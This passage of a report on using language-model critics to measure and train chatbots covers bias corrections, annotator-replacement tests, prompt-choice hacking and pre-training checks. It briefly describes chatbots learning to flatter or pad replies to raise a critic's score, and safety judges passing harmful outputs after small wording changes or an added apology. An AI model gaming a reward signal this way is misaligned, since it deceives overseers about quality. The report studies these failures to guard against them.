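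The two methods rely on different assumptions. Basic prediction-powered inference needs a labelled sample that is representative of the conversations being assessed, so a sample enriched with faults would bias the estimate unless the developer applied weights. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction tolerates an enriched sample, as long as the critic's recall and false-alarm rate are the same in the sample as in the conversations being assessed.

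That condition can fail when the chatbot changes. Suppose 5% of an old chatbot's conversations are faulty, and the new chatbot's faults are subtler, so the critic's recall drops from 60% to 30%. If 6% of the new conversations are faulty, the critic flags 3.8% of them. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives an estimate of 2.9%, so the developer reports a large improvement even though the share of faulty conversations rose from 5% to 6%.

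Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. He had two models answer questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with known answers, and other models judge the answers. Youden's J summarizes a judge's quality as recall minus the false-alarm rate. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a useless one, and 0.58 for the critic in the table.

| Judge | Subject | Youden's J on Gemma 3's answers | Youden's J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
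| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large | Mathematics | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| | Biology | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 | Mathematics | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| | Biology | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In mathematics, each judge was about equally good on both models' answers, and the corrected comparisons worked fairly well. In biology, the judges were much worse on Gemma 3's answers, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models gave a confidently negative difference in accuracy when the true difference was positive. In Fiedler's simulations, such a correction could be less accurate than no correction. He recommends publishing J for each model and the difference between them. Developers therefore need human labels for every new chatbot, at least until several releases have shown that the critic's errors are stable.

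### Whether the critic can replace an annotator

No recall or kappa is high enough for every purpose, and a person wouldn't score perfectly either. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore ask whether a model represents a group of annotators as well as one of its own members does. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items:

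1. Leave out one annotator.
2. On each item, compare how well the critic and the omitted annotator each match the remaining annotators. Ties count for both.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the critic did at least as well, $\rho^f$, and the share on which the annotator did at least as well, $\rho^h$.
4. Test whether $\rho^f$ is significantly greater than $\rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the lower cost of the critic.
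5. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for the number of tests.

The critic passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators, so with three annotators it has to beat two. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers.

Suppose the critic and one annotator tie on 80 of 100 conversations, the critic does better on 8 and the annotator does better on 12. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.88 and $\rho^h$ is 0.92. The critic wins if the allowance is 0.15, because the gap of 0.04 is significantly smaller than that, but not if the allowance is 0.1. Since the result can depend on the allowance, the developer should choose it before the labelling starts.

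Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o, on ten sets of human labels. At least one model passed on nine of the sets with some form of prompt. None passed on MT-Bench, in which experts choose the better of two chatbot conversations, the task most like a conversation critic's. Results also varied within a single set. When the models judged replies to queer teenagers who had asked for emotional support, all of them passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the ten questions, often those that required more understanding of the teenager's situation. These models are old now, but the variation is a good reason to test each criterion separately.

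A critic that never flags anything could pass this test on production conversations, where faults are rare. In one set, experts gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency, and a model that always gave the top score would have passed because it nearly always tied. Calderon and colleagues propose weighting each item by how rare its majority label is. If 5 of 100 conversations are faulty, each faulty one then counts 19 times as much as a sound one. This weighting is fairer, but the 100 conversations then provide only as much information as about 19 equally weighted ones, so the developer needs a larger sample or one with a higher share of faulty conversations.

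Omar, Dror and colleagues' *AltRA-Test* (2026), a successor to the test, avoids part of this problem. The researcher repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label, and compares the group's agreement before and after, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if disagreement rises by significantly less than 10%. Different people can label different items, which suits a developer with many part-time annotators. If three annotators had an alpha of 0.60 and 5% of conversations were faulty, replacing one annotator with a critic that never flags anything would lower alpha to about 0.29. The permitted fall is 0.04, so that critic would fail.

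Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 models and 20 sets of labels for text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt that asked them to reason first, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. On DICES-350, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, ten of the eleven models lowered agreement among annotators. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

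One set of images also had known correct answers, so the test's decisions could be checked against them. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average annotator passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Passing the test means little if the annotators hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass when alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. A model that shares the annotators' bias, such as a preference for flattery, can also pass.

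A developer with only one clinician can't use either test in its normal form. For this situation, Calderon and colleagues suggest a variant that uses the clinician's labels as the standard and compares the critic with less qualified annotators. This helps the developer decide whether to give the remaining conversations to the critic or to those annotators, but any mistake the clinician makes becomes part of the standard.

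### Wrong conclusions from mostly correct labels

A critic can label most conversations correctly and still lead a developer to the wrong conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 language models. They used the models' labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. About 31% of the conclusions were wrong with the best models, and about half were wrong with small models. The most common mistake was missing a real difference.

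A developer who compares two chatbots is testing a similar hypothesis. Suppose flattery occurs in 10% of one chatbot's conversations and 8% of the other's. If the critic misses slightly more flattery from the first, perhaps because that chatbot phrases it more politely, the measured difference may disappear. Baumann and colleagues found that conclusions were least reliable near the usual threshold of statistical significance, where the error rate approached 70%.

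Choosing the critic or its prompt after seeing the results is even riskier. By choosing among models and a few prompt wordings, someone could have produced a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where no difference existed, and reversed the direction of 68% of the real differences. Wording the prompt carefully did little to reduce the average risk. These figures are the reason for the first step of the procedure. A developer who does try five prompts should report the results of all five.

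In some of these tests, using 100 human labels led to fewer false discoveries than using 100,000 model labels. The false discovery rate was about 10% with human labels alone, compared with 30 to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction. Statistical corrections lowered that rate but raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. The developer has to decide which mistake is worse. Missing a real increase in replies that encourage self-harm is probably worse than investigating a false one, but a false discovery is worse when the developer wants to claim publicly that the new model flatters less.

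The study used social science tasks rather than chatbot reviews, and newer models may do better. But it found no relation between how well human annotators agreed on a task and how often the models' labels led to wrong conclusions, so a clear rubric is not enough to protect against wrong conclusions.

### Whether critics measure what they claim to measure

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that human labels, which this report has so far treated as the standard, are a weaker standard than they look. In the social science terms they borrow, a measure is *reliable* if it gives similar results when repeated, and *valid* if it captures the concept it is supposed to. A bathroom scale that always shows three kilos too many is reliable but not valid.

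Researchers mostly defend model judges by showing that the judges' scores correlate with human ones. Chehbouni and colleagues object that the human scores may not be valid either, because studies often define their criteria vaguely or not at all. Their example is the fluency of summaries. In the original study, annotators compared five summaries at a time and rated each from 1 to 5. Later studies asked models for ratings from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 100, or for a choice between two summaries, and one left out the definition of fluency. Such scores may correlate highly without anyone knowing what they have in common.

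Some researchers doubt that critics judge the substance of a reply. In experiments they cite, small wording changes led safety judges to classify up to 100% of harmful outputs as harmless, and adding an apology could make an unsafe reply pass. When developers use such judges to generate training data, select replies and evaluate the finished model, the same mistake can enter at every stage.

A defender of critics can reply that much of this criticism applies to people too. If human ratings of fluency are poorly defined, going back to human raters doesn't solve the problem. The critic at least applies a written rubric that others can read, and researchers can run it thousands of times to expose its errors, which is more than any annotator could manage. Passing a replacement test also shows only that a critic is as good as one more annotator from the same group, which is a more modest claim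 than the one under attack. Chehbouni and colleagues themselves see a use for model judges in carefully designed evaluations, for instance to spare people from reading traumatic material.

The reply to this objection is convincing for narrow criteria. The text shows whether a chatbot asked which city issued the parking fine, and there is little doubt about what a "yes" means. The objection is much stronger against a single score for "ethics" or "helpfulness", because the critic and the annotators could agree closely while both respond to a warm tone.

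For a broad criterion such as good advice, the developer needs evidence from outside the conversation. Experts could look up the real appeal deadlines for 200 conversations about fines, or researchers could ask 200 users a month later what they did with the advice. If conversations with high scores were no better than those with low scores, the score would not be a valid measure of good advice, even if its kappa was high.

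### Stricter checks before training

A critic that is accurate enough for reporting how common a fault is can still be too inaccurate for training. The Rogan-Gladen correction can turn a reported rate of 3% into 1.5%, but it doesn't identify which of the flagged conversations are false alarms. In the table of 1,000 conversations, 20 of the 50 flags are wrong, so a developer who trained against all 50 replies would teach the chatbot to avoid 20 good ones. For the fault that occurs in 0.01% of messages, more than nine in ten of the training examples would be wrong.

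A second check can remove many of these false alarms. Suppose people, or a critic from another company, review the 1,095 flags from that example and keep 90% of the real faults and 5% of the false alarms. About 86 real faults and 50 false alarms remain, so 63% of the flags are correct instead of 9%. For serious and rare faults, it seems reasonable to have people confirm every flag, since there are so few.

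The developer also has to know which way the critic errs in each category, which a replacement test doesn't show. If a critic ties with an expert on 90 of 100 conversations and does worse on the other 10, it wins with an allowance of 0.2, even if all 10 involve flattery. Training on its verdicts would then teach the chatbot to flatter. When the verdicts are preferences between two replies, about 90 labelled pairs per category are enough to measure the critic's accuracy to within 10 points, which is barely enough to distinguish a critic that is right 60% of the time from chance. Twelve categories take about 1,100 pairs, and labelling them costs little compared with training a chatbot on a reversed signal.

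Before training, the developer can also test the critic with known tricks. People or a model add an apology, some self-praise or two paragraphs of padding to a few hundred replies, and the developer counts how often the score goes up. A small bonus for padding is acceptable in a critic used for reporting if all the chatbots it compares are about equally wordy, but not in one used for training, because the chatbot may learn to pad its replies to get a higher score.

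The checks have to continue during training because a chatbot may learn a trick only after hundreds of steps, as the experiments with planted biases showed. At regular intervals, the developer can have people compare 400 pairs of new and old replies without knowing which reply is new or how the critic scored them. This measures their preference to within about 5 percentage points. If the critic's score keeps rising while people stop preferring the new replies, the developer should stop the run and look at what changed.

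The people who make these comparisons should not be the ones who wrote the rubric, and they should see some conversations outside the rubric's categories. Otherwise they will look for the same things as the critic and may miss problems the rubric leaves out, such as a chatbot that has started saying goodbye in the middle of a conversation.
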